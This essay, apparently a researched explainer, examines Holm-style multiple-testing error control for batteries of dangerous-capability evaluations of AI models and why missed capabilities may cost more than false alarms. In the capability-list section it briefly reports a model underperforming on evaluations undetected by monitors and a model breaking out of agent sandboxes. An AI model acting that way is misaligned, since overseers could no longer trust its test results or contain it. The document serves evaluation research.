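# Holm-style step-down error control in batteries of dangerous-capability evaluations, and the cost of a missed capability

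## What is being decided when a model is tested for several dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and outside organisations often run their own. A model can be dangerous in one field and harmless in another, so testers run a set of evaluations, called a battery, and judge each capability separately. They clear a capability when they declare it absent and flag it when they declare it present. Either verdict can be wrong, and the more capabilities the battery covers, the more likely it is that at least one verdict is wrong.

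In 1979 Sture Holm published a procedure that limits the chance of any false alarm across a set of tests. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, extended it to data that arrive one observation at a time and added a limit on misses. They intended it for clinical trials that measure several outcomes at once, and for related work in disease surveillance, genomics, the inspection of goods and financial trading. One of their examples is the Women's Health Initiative, a very large prevention study, which dropped its cardiovascular outcomes for hormone therapy in 2002 and its cancer outcomes in 2005 but continued to follow participants for dementia. People who test AI models work to short deadlines, so they would also like to stop early wherever the answer is already clear. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit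 got access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Bartroff and Song did not design their procedure for AI. Using it on dangerous-capability evaluations is a proposal, and no developer or testing institute appears to have adopted it.

### Which capabilities, and what a verdict sets in motion

In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno calls a skill dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. An impressive skill may not meet that standard. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges.

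Developers' lists of such capabilities overlap heavily. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's report on its member AI developers' practices, assessments usually cover the first three fields below, and some developers add the fourth. The examples come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that OpenAI published with that model.

- Help with weapons, chiefly biological and chemical, sometimes radiological and nuclear. OpenAI asks the model to work out why a laboratory procedure failed, on the theory that hands-on laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices.
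- Cyberattack. The tests ask whether a model can find flaws in software and turn them into working break-ins.
- Autonomous AI research. OpenAI gives the model 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix.
- Sabotage, meaning the ability to deceive overseers and undermine their control. When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing, the model could do it.

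*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of an international conference, adds psychological manipulation. It also distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensities, or how likely it is to use them. The distinction matters most for sabotage, because a test that instructs the model to evade its monitors measures only whether it can do so.

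Flagging a dangerous capability seldom prevents a model's release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. OpenAI isolated its test environments, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, it reported that further testing had confirmed the flag, and two days later it released Astra with stronger safeguards.

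OpenAI rated Astra lower in the other categories, at High (one level below Critical) for biology and chemistry and below High for AI self-improvement. In November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High on self-improvement too, while GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, stayed below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The battery therefore yields several decisions, each of which determines whether a set of precautions applies. Wrongly flagging a capability leads to unnecessary precautions, and wrongly clearing one means releasing the model without precautions it needs.

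### One evaluation as a stream of trials

We can attach probabilities to these mistakes by treating the evaluation of one capability as a series of repeated trials. In each trial the model attempts a task, and a grader scores the attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0). The sequence of scores is called the stream for that capability. The simplest assumption is that every trial succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the trials before it. Evaluators don't know p, so they run the trials to learn enough about it to clear or flag the model for that capability.

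OpenAI's Sandbox Bench comes close to this form. It has 22 challenges, each of which asks the model to break through the kind of software that confines AI agents. To solve a challenge, the model must recover a hidden string. Astra solved 10 of the 22, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. If the 22 attempts were independent trials with a common p, a standard 95% confidence interval for Astra's true rate would run from about 27% to 65%, around its score of 45%. But a common p is doubtful, because Astra broke four of five targets in one category of software, five of fourteen in another and one of three in the last. Mixed difficulty is not a problem if testers draw each task at random from a large pool, since p is then the average over the pool. The assumption is harder to justify for a fixed list in a fixed order.

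The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of tasks. On a 60-question test of the unwritten know-how behind biological weapons, Astra answered 63% correctly. Many of the remaining responses were refusals, which come from safety training and may hide what the model knows. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90%, above the company's threshold of 80%.

p is the success rate under a particular elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Better elicitation can raise p, which is why OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability. The Singapore Consensus (Song et al.) goes further and concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. A statistical procedure can limit the chance of a wrong verdict about p, but no number of trials can establish whether p captures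 the danger.

Several of OpenAI's biology tests score how closely a model's predictions match laboratory measurements, rather than recording successes and failures. Developers also judge new models by comparing them with older ones. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than its earlier model Mythos 5, and chose its protections accordingly. Bartroff and Song allow data other than successes and failures, provided that each stream has a test with known error rates. A judgement that one model is no riskier than another does not by itself have known error rates.

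### Two thresholds and the zone between them

A verdict on p needs a threshold, but a single threshold, with models flagged above it and cleared below it, cannot limit both kinds of error. Suppose the threshold is 40% and the test flags a model whose true rate is exactly 40% no more than one time in twenty. A model whose true rate is 40.1% produces almost the same data, so the test flags it hardly more often and misses it about nineteen times in twenty. More trials narrow the range of rates above the threshold where misses are common, but do not eliminate it.

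The remedy is to leave a gap between two success rates. A capability counts as absent at or below the acceptable rate, p0, and as present at or above a higher dangerous rate, p1. Bartroff and Song's worked illustration uses p0 = 0.4 and p1 = 0.6, values that are convenient for arithmetic and have no connection with AI. With that gap, roughly 40 trials are enough to hold false alarms to 5% and misses to about 20%. Lowering p1 to 0.5 raises the requirement to about 150 trials, and lowering it to 0.41 raises it to about 15,000.

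| True success rate | Tester clears | Tester flags |
|---|---|---|
| p at most p0 | correct | false alarm |
| p between p0 and p1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| p at least p1 | missed capability | correct |

When a model's true success rate lies between the thresholds, neither verdict counts as an error. The test still clears or flags the model, but there is no guaranteed limit on how often it clears a model whose true rate is 0.55 when p1 is 0.6. Whoever sets p1 therefore decides which success rates the developer is willing to overlook. That is a judgement about harm, and it has to come from people who understand the weapon or network in question.

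The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. By default, the null hypothesis is that p is at most p0, which means the capability is presumed absent. Rejecting the null hypothesis means flagging, and accepting it means clearing. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which under this default is a false alarm. A type II error is the acceptance of a false null hypothesis, which here is a missed capability. If the tester presumed the capability present instead, the two labels would swap.

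The usual measure of evidence against a null hypothesis is the p-value, which is different from the success rate p. It is the probability, computed as if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as strong as the one the tester got. Suppose a model succeeds in 13 of 20 trials and p0 is 0.4. A model with a true success rate of 0.4 would succeed at least 13 times with probability 0.021, so that is the p-value. For 12 successes, the p-value is 0.057. A tester who flags whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 will therefore flag at 13 successes or more.

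That rule keeps the false alarm rate down to 2.1%, but 58% of the time it clears a model whose true success rate is 0.6. A p-value is calculated without p1, so a test based only on p-values gives no guarantee about the capabilities it clears. Doubling the evaluation to 40 trials and flagging at 22 or more successes lowers the miss rate at 0.6 to 21%, with false alarms still just under 4%.

### How errors add up across the battery

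Now let the battery contain k capabilities, each with its own stream and its own true success rate. The familywise false-alarm rate is the probability that the tester flags at least one capability whose true rate is at most p0. The familywise miss rate is the probability that the tester clears at least one capability whose true rate is at least p1. A procedure controls both rates if the false-alarm rate never exceeds a limit α and the miss rate never exceeds a limit β, whatever the true success rates are. (Bartroff and Song's definition of the miss rate has "rejected" where they mean "accepted"; *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) has the correct wording.) Both rates treat one error and five errors alike.

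If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that none of them gives one is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. The chance of at least one miss grows with the number of tests in the same way. The table uses 5% and 20% as the error rates of a single test because Bartroff and Song describe those values as commonly used.

| Capabilities in the battery | At least one false alarm, if all are absent | At least one miss, if all are present |
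|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |

In a real battery, the model will usually have some of the capabilities and lack others. Tests can miss only the capabilities it has, and can raise false alarms only for those it lacks. If it lacks three and has two, the same tests give a 14% chance of at least one false alarm and a 36% chance of at least one miss. The tester doesn't know in advance which capabilities the model has, so an error limit is useful only if it holds for every possible combination.

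These calculations assume for simplicity that the streams are independent. But one AI model produces all of them, and programming skill helps with both cyberattack and machine-learning research. If five capabilities were absent and their streams always gave identical results, the chance of a false alarm would stay at 5%, as with a single test. Other patterns of dependence can make the chance slightly higher than it is under independence, but it can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 25% for five tests and 50% for ten. A tester who doesn't know how the streams depend on one another has to plan for those upper figures.

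## How does Holm's procedure work, and why can it hide dangerous capabilities?

The simplest way to stop false alarms from accumulating is to make every test stricter. Under the Bonferroni correction, a tester divides the limit α among the k capabilities in the battery and flags a capability only if its p-value is at most α/k. With α at 5% and five capabilities, the threshold is 1%.

Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that this works. If the model lacks m of the k capabilities, each of those m can cause a false alarm with probability at most α/k. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of these probabilities, however the streams depend on one another. That sum is at most m × α/k, which is no more than α because m is at most k.

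The same arithmetic shows that the correction is often stricter than necessary. If the model lacks only two of five capabilities, the sum is 2%, well below the 5% the tester was willing to accept. The other 3% guards against false alarms on capabilities the model has, where a false alarm is impossible. Holm found a way to use some of that spare allowance without knowing in advance which capabilities are present.

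### Flagging one capability at a time

In *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, Holm (1979) proposed testing the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxing the threshold after each flag.

1. Sort the k p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/k. If it is larger than α/k, clear every capability and stop. Otherwise flag that capability and go on.
3. Compare the next p-value with α/(k−1), the one after it with α/(k−2), and so on. The last p-value, if the procedure gets that far, faces α itself.
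4. At the first p-value above its threshold, stop. Clear that capability and all those after it.

In a hypothetical example, a battery tests five capabilities with 50 trials each, using an acceptable success rate p0 of 5% and α = 5%. A model whose true success rate is 5% would average 2.5 successes per 50 trials.

| Capability | Successes in 50 | p-value | Holm's threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
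| Cyberattack | 9 | 0.0008 | 0.0100 | flag |
| Biological weapons | 7 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | flag |
| Sabotage | 6 | 0.038 | 0.0167 | clear, and stop |
| AI research | 4 | 0.24 | not reached | clear |
| Manipulation | 2 | 0.72 | not reached | clear |

The Bonferroni correction would compare all five p-values with 0.01 and flag only cyberattack. Holm's procedure also flags biological weapons, because after the first flag it divides the 5% among four capabilities instead of five. It does not flag sabotage, which a tester would have flagged at the 5% level if that evaluation had been run alone. Once a p-value misses its threshold, the procedure stops and flags none of the remaining capabilities. If AI research and manipulation had also scored 6 successes, the last of the three would have met its own threshold of 0.05, but the procedure would have stopped two steps earlier.

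Holm's thresholds are never lower than Bonferroni's α/k, so his procedure flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more. Holm concluded that it should replace Bonferroni wherever Bonferroni was used. His example had ten independent tests, each with a normally distributed measurement and a standard deviation of 1. Four effects were absent, four were large (6 standard deviations) and two were moderate (3 standard deviations). Bonferroni detected both moderate effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's procedure did so with probability 0.565. The large effects nearly always pass the first four steps, so the moderate ones are tested at α/6 or higher instead of α/10.

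### Why the limit on false alarms survives

Holm's procedure relaxes the thresholds but still keeps the total chance of a false alarm within α. To see why, suppose again that the model lacks m of the k capabilities and that the tester flags at least one of those m. Every flag before the first false one was correct, and the tester could have correctly flagged at most k − m capabilities. So when the first false flag occurred, at least m capabilities, including the one falsely flagged, were still undecided. Holm's threshold is α divided by the number still undecided, so it was at most α/m.

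A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the m absent capabilities to have a p-value of α/m or less. Each does with probability at most α/m, so by Boole's inequality the probability that at least one does is at most m × α/m = α, whether or not the tester knows m.

The argument makes no assumption about how the streams depend on one another. Bartroff and Lai (2011) point out in *Multistage tests of multiple hypotheses* that it needs only valid p-values: when a capability is absent, the probability that its p-value is at or below any level x must be no greater than x. Needing no dependence assumption suits a battery in which nobody has measured how success in one field correlates with success in another. But the procedure detects less than one built on known correlations would. When the tests are known to be independent, the improvement from using that fact is tiny. With ten capabilities,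 Holm's formula for that case raises the first threshold from 0.5% to about 0.51%.

Holm's thresholds can be derived from a more general method called closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976. The tester considers every possible group of capabilities, from single ones up to the whole battery. For each group, the tester tests the null hypothesis that the model lacks all of its members, with a false-alarm rate of at most α. The tester flags a capability only if the tests reject every group that contains it. One group consists of exactly the capabilities that the model lacks. Any false alarm requires rejecting that group, which happens with probability at most α, so the probability of a false alarm anywhere in the battery is also at most α.

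Five capabilities form 31 groups and ten form 1,023, so testing every group could be laborious. The work is shorter when each group test is a Bonferroni test, which rejects a group of size g if its smallest p-value is at most α/g. The result is then exactly Holm's procedure, as *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test* (Hommel, 1988) notes, and at most k comparisons replace all the group tests. In the invented battery, sabotage fails because the group of sabotage, AI research and manipulation is not rejected. Its smallest p-value is 0.038, above the 0.0167 threshold for a group of three. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) likewise describes Holm's procedure as the version of closed testing that gives every member of a group equal weight.

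### What the stricter thresholds miss

All of these guarantees concern false alarms, because the null hypothesis is still that p is at most p0. Holm wrote that rejecting a null hypothesis counts as a "discovery" but accepting one does not, because nothing limits the chance of accepting one wrongly. But people act on both results in an evaluation battery.

Hommel made up a set of ten p-values that shows how much evidence Holm's procedure can leave unused. Nine of them are below 0.05, and the tenth is 0.0605. The smallest, 0.0021, passes Holm's first threshold of 0.005. The second, 0.0074, fails the next threshold of 0.0056, and the procedure stops with one rejection. If these were ten independent evaluations of a model with none of the capabilities, nine p-values below 0.05 would practically never occur. Holm's procedure does not take this pattern into account because it relies on Bonferroni's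 group test, which uses only the smallest p-value in each group. Hommel's procedure replaces it with a group test that uses all the p-values in the group, and rejects three of the ten hypotheses. The new group test is valid when the p-values are independent, but not under every kind of dependence.

To calculate the miss rate, the tester must also choose a dangerous rate, p1. Suppose a battery has ten streams of 50 trials each, with p0 = 5% and p1 = 20%. (These numbers are also illustrative.) A tester who uses the 5% level for each stream, without correcting for the size of the battery, flags a capability at 6 or more successes. A model whose true rate is 20% averages 10 successes and falls short of 6 only 4.8% of the time. Holm's first threshold is 0.5%, which requires 8 successes, and the same model falls short of that 19% of the time, about four times as often.

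The effect grows when several capabilities are dangerous. If three of the ten streams have a true rate of 20% and are independent, the chance of missing at least one of them rises from 14% without correction to 47% with Holm's procedure. In return, if the other seven streams have a true rate of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 24% to about 2%. This is well under the 5% limit because the number of successes must be whole. Seven successes give a p-value of 0.012, which is too high for Holm's first threshold of 0.005, so passing it takes eight, which give a p-value of 0.003.

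Holm's later thresholds are meant to reduce the loss, but in this battery they don't drop until the seventh step. The procedure requires 8 successes at each of the first six steps, 7 at the next three and 6 at the last. The table gives the chance of missing at least one dangerous capability, assuming independent streams and a true success rate of 5% wherever the capability is absent.

| Dangerous streams out of ten | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm |
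|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 33% | 82% | 60% |
| 10 | 39% | 88% | 46% |

When three of the ten capabilities are dangerous, Holm's procedure does no better than Bonferroni, because it would have to flag six capabilities before the threshold dropped, and at least three of those flags would be false alarms. When all ten are dangerous, most of the loss disappears. Holm's procedure therefore helps mainly when almost all of a model's capabilities are dangerous. A model with one or two dangerous capabilities among many harmless ones is still tested against the full, strict threshold.

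More trials would offset the extra misses that the correction causes. With 76 trials per stream instead of 50, a tester could set the cutoff at 10 successes, meet Holm's first threshold and miss a dangerous stream 4.5% of the time, slightly less often than with 50 trials and no correction. But Holm's procedure doesn't require these extra trials, because α doesn't limit the miss rate.

### The size of the battery

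Holm's first threshold depends on how many capabilities the battery contains, so a tester can make a dangerous capability harder to flag by adding evaluations of harmless ones. In the example, 6 successes are enough to flag a capability tested alone. A battery of four requires 7 at the first step, a battery of ten requires 8, and a battery of sixteen requires 9. With a threshold of 9, a model with a true rate of 20% goes unflagged 31% of the time. The effect is the same when a developer adds the evaluations out of caution.

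Pawitan and Sjölander describe a similar puzzle in medicine. A cancer trial compared a drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics, and the best p-value, for a measure of how well patients function, was 0.007. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by ten, giving 0.07, so nothing in the trial is significant. But if the researchers had shared only that measure with another group, that group could have claimed a significant result from the same data. Similarly, two laboratories could each see an AI model succeed in 7 of 50 cyberattack trials and reach different conclusions. The laboratory that tested nothing else would flag the capability, while the one that tested it among ten might clear it. Mathematics alone can't determine which tests belong together.

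Holm offered a partial remedy for batteries in which some hypotheses matter more than others. The tester gives each capability a weight, and at every step the procedure divides α among the remaining capabilities in proportion to their weights. Suppose two of the ten capabilities have a weight of 4 and the other eight have a weight of 1. At the first step, each of the two has a threshold of 1.25%, which requires 7 successes, and a dangerous one goes unflagged 10% of the time instead of 19% under equal weights. Each of the other eight has a threshold of 0.31%, which requires 9 successes and raises its miss rate to 31%. Weighting therefore shifts misses toward the capabilities the tester considers less important. The tester has to rank the harms before seeing the data, and the procedure still doesn't limit the total number of misses.

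### Should a tester correct at all?

Some researchers would drop the correction. The best-known statement of that view is Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Rothman objected that correcting for several comparisons reduces false alarms where there is no effect only by increasing misses where there is one. He also argued that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever the data show, whereas science assumes that nature follows laws which observation can uncover. He thought scientists should follow up leads that may turn out to be wrong, and should not miss important findings because they made many comparisons.

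Much of this carries over to dangerous capabilities, where a flag can also be a reason to investigate further. For example, OpenAI's first "Critical" flag on Astra led to more tests, which might have exposed a false alarm. But if a tester wrongly clears a capability, there may be no follow-up.

Rothman's attack on the premise that chance explains everything is weaker. Andrew Frane replies that Bonferroni and many similar methods don't need that premise, because they control the familywise error rate even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. The proof of Holm's procedure supports his reply, since it works for any number m of absent capabilities. But his reply doesn't answer the complaint about misses. In the ten-stream battery with three dangerous capabilities, the guarantee against false alarms holds, and the tester still misses at least one dangerous capability 47% of the time.

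In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) accept that complaint but reject Rothman's general rule. They call it unwise never to adjust when a study involves several interdependent hypotheses. In a large search through many weak possibilities, they argue, people cannot judge by intuition alone how many of the striking results are flukes. In genetics, for example, researchers who tested one candidate gene at a time from about 1980 to the early 2000s produced few findings that others could replicate, according to Pawitan and Sjölander. Studies of the whole genome now test millions of variants and use a Bonferroni-based threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Geneticists accept that this threshold misses real effects because they have more leads than they can pursue.

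Greenland and Hofman are nearly as critical of Bonferroni. They consider it justified only where real effects are very unlikely and false positives are so much worse than false negatives that detecting a few percent of the real effects is acceptable. The first condition already looks doubtful for the strongest AI models, since OpenAI flagged Astra in two of the three categories it rated. The second depends on how much harm each error does. Greenland (2021), in *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, argues that the right adjustment is so sensitive to these harms that people with different stakes will inevitably disagree about it, and that nobody can justify a decision without stating them.

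Drug regulators treat claims of benefit differently from warnings of harm. The US regulator, the FDA, tells companies running confirmatory trials always to consider adjusting for multiple comparisons, and to explain in the analysis plan if they think it unnecessary. Without adjustment, a company that tests a drug on many outcomes could advertise whichever one came out well by luck. In Europe, EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) gives similar advice on claims that a drug works, but calls adjustment "counterproductive" when a company runs many tests as a "flagging device" for possible risks. Under this guidance, some false flags are acceptable, and experts judge how plausible the flags are from what they already know about the drug.

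A battery of dangerous-capability evaluations is more like a search for a drug's side effects than a test of whether the drug works. By that analogy, a tester should hesitate to apply Holm's procedure to the null hypothesis that each capability is absent. However, an uncorrected battery with no flags does not prove a model safe. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, repeats the European advice on flagging and adds that failing to prove a harm is different from proving its absence. A developer who wants to claim that a capability is absent has to make its presence the null hypothesis and reject it. The familywise error limit then applies to missed capabilities.

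## Why would a missed capability cost more than a false alarm?

Assuming a capability is present protects against misses but produces more false alarms. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a miss does more damage than a false alarm. Manufacturers faced a similar choice a century ago, when they began to judge whole batches from samples.

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) looked for the cheapest inspection that would still protect the buyer. When an inspector checks only a sample, the chance of accepting a bad batch is called the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one is called the producer's risk. ASQ, a professional society for quality control, credits both concepts to Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories. The consumer's risk corresponds to the chance of a missed capability, and the producer's risk to the chance of a false alarm.

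In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) consider a batch of 1,000 parts for a buyer who will not tolerate 3% defective. They set the chance of accepting a batch that bad, called the consumer's risk, at 10%. The plan that then needs the least inspection is to test 170 parts and accept the batch if at most two are defective. If the factory's usual defect rate is 0.45%, its batches fail 4.2% of the time. When a batch fails, someone inspects all the remaining parts, so a false alarm only adds inspection work. When a batch is accepted, its remaining parts go out unchecked.

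The philosopher Richard Rudner extended the point to science in general in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argues that accepting a hypothesis requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

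Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applies the idea to studies of whether pollutants called dioxins cause cancer in rats. Too many false negatives lead to weak regulation, which harms public health, and too many false positives lead to excessive regulation, which burdens industry. Douglas thinks it implausible to give weight to only one of these harms. Both kinds of error also matter in AI evaluations, so although a missed capability may be much worse than a false alarm, someone has to show how much worse.

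### How large is the harm, and can anyone undo it?

The worst outcomes of a miss, such as a pandemic, are far more costly than a delayed product, but their size alone doesn't show that a miss is worse than a false alarm. A miss causes such an outcome only if someone uses the capability and the safeguards prompted by a flag would have stopped them. As an invented example, suppose one miss in a thousand leads to an attack that does $100 billion in damage, and safeguards would have prevented half of these attacks. The expected cost of a miss is then $50 million, so a false alarm that costs the developer $50 million in delay is just as bad.

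The harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, a developer who discovers a miss can add safeguards or withdraw the model. This doesn't work once the weights are published, because anyone can copy them. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes that nobody can contain such models after release, and that other people can retrain them to bypass their safeguards. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found misuse of these models harder to prevent and trace.

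Publishing a model's weights also removes an advantage that testers normally have over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Once attackers have the weights, through publication or theft, they are on roughly equal terms with evaluators, and they can keep improving their methods after the evaluation ends.

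A false alarm also does more harm when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public, so a flag may lead the developer not to publish at all, leaving researchers who needed the weights without them. But the developer can later reverse a decision to withhold the weights, unlike a decision to publish them. This supports a stricter standard for publishing weights than for offering the same model as a hosted service.

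### Which mistake comes to light?

When an evaluation flags a capability, evaluators can test it further. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered process that grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. Evaluators begin with cheap tests. If the model clearly fails them, testing can stop. If the results are inconclusive or suggest higher risk, evaluators move on to more realistic and expensive tests.

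Later tests can then correct a false alarm in the first tier, but not a miss. If a cheap first test misses a capability 20% of the time and testing stops when it finds nothing, the whole process misses that capability at least 20% of the time, however good the later tests are. If the first test raises false alarms 20% of the time and an independent second test does so 5% of the time, both tests wrongly flag only 1% of harmless models. The first test should therefore have a low miss rate, and testers can tolerate a fair number of false alarms from it.

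Success on an easy test is weak evidence of danger. HonestCyberEval, one of the tests that Mougan and colleagues discuss, gives the model the segments of code that contain deliberately planted flaws, whereas a real attacker would have to find the vulnerable segments. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but one that succeeds has not shown that it could carry out a real attack. The sensible response to such a success is to run a harder test before deciding on restrictions.

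This argument assumes that people investigate flags honestly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han warn in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) that testers may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, especially close to a deadline. Follow-up testing can then lead them to reject a correct flag and miss the capability.

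A decision to clear a model is not always final, because testers evaluate new versions of the model. In April 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later AISI found that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If a developer had cleared models because they failed that second test, the verdict would soon have been out of date. Retesting can reveal this, but only after people have relied on the old result for some time.

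Bova and colleagues built a theoretical model of that delay. In the model, danger runs from 0 to 10, and decision-makers want to know when an AI system crosses a threshold at 5. Tests detect danger at some rate at each level. The chance that they have not yet revealed the crossing is e^(−A), where A is the detection rate added up over all the levels between the threshold and the system's true level.

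In the weaker of the two basic scenarios, the results correspond to a steady rate of about 0.5 per level. By the time the true level reaches 10, A is 2.5 and the chance of having missed the crossing is about 8%. When the tests detect the crossing, they do so 1.5 levels late on average. If testers run short of hard tests and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, A falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold lies well inside the thinly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%.

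In these illustrative numbers, misses become common at the levels where hard tests are scarce, which are also the levels where a miss would do the most harm. We can't use the model to judge whether a miss is worse than a false alarm, because Bova and colleagues assume for simplicity that false alarms never happen.

### What do repeated attempts change?

A model that usually fails may still help someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 5% success rate, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. At the 30% rate that Mythos Preview achieved on AISI's first network, five attempts give an 83% chance. Repeated attempts also help attackers get past safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeed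 about half the time when they have ten attempts.

The formula can overstate the chance of at least one success. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports results for an AI agent that made three attempts at each of about 3,000 computing tasks and succeeded on 16% of attempts on average. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the agent would have solved about 40% of the tasks at least once and about 12 tasks on all three attempts. It actually solved 27.9% at least once and 129 tasks on all three attempts. Some tasks were easy for it, and many were so far out of reach that retrying didn't help much. This limits an attacker who needs one particular target, but an attacker who will settle for any victim can move on to easier ones.

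The user also has to be able to retry easily and recognise a success. An attacker can often do both with software, by running a program again and seeing whether it worked, though a failed break-in may alert the defenders. A novice growing a pathogen may lose weeks to each failure and not know what went wrong.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can respond safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. If it does so once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly find nothing, but a billion requests will produce about 1,000 cases. Douglas describes the same problem with dioxins. A study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect one extra cancer per hundred animals, yet regulators who protect millions of people care about even smaller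 risks.

Retries are a reason to set a low dangerous rate, p1. If users can try twenty times, a capability with a 5% success rate may count as present. Retries are not a separate reason to think that a miss at a given p1 is worse. A tester who lowers p1 because of retries and also treats a miss as worse for that reason counts the retries twice.

### What do false alarms cost?

The first consequence of a false alarm is delay. Mougan and colleagues write that a demanding evaluation can require computing power, staff time and access to sensitive parts of the model, and can sometimes disrupt a release. They want regulators to weigh this burden against the size of the developer, because the same test is harder on a small company. Under EU law a regulator's demands must be proportionate, so an expensive test needs to provide information that a cheaper one would not.

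Restrictions also affect people with good reasons to use a model. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release. Defenders without access couldn't use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Any flag can lead to such restrictions, but Mythos was not a false alarm by AISI's measurements. A falsely flagged model lacks the dangerous capability, so restricting it doesn't deprive defenders of a powerful hacking tool. Defenders, biologists and students still lose ordinary help when safeguards block their harmless questions because they resemble dangerous ones.

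Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore flags. Suppose a capability is present in 100 of 1,000 evaluations. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate produces 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 36% of its flags are false. If the tester makes the test more sensitive, cutting the miss rate to 5% but raising the false-alarm rate to 20%, it produces 95 correct flags and 180 false ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false. If staff respond by dismissing one flag in six without looking, they examine only about 79 of the 95 correct flags, slightly fewer than the 80 from the less sensitive test.

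A standard can also become so strict that no model ever passes. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on a single attempt. If a developer could never rule out such a jump, no clean result could clear a model, and there would be little point in running the test.

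Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes more narrowly that a benchmark of ordinary size can provide strong evidence of safety if the harm is common enough, but that no benchmark of feasible size can if the harm is sufficiently rare. For rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for ever larger benchmarks. A strict standard is workable only if developers have another route to release, such as strong safeguards.

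### How does a cost ratio become a release rule?

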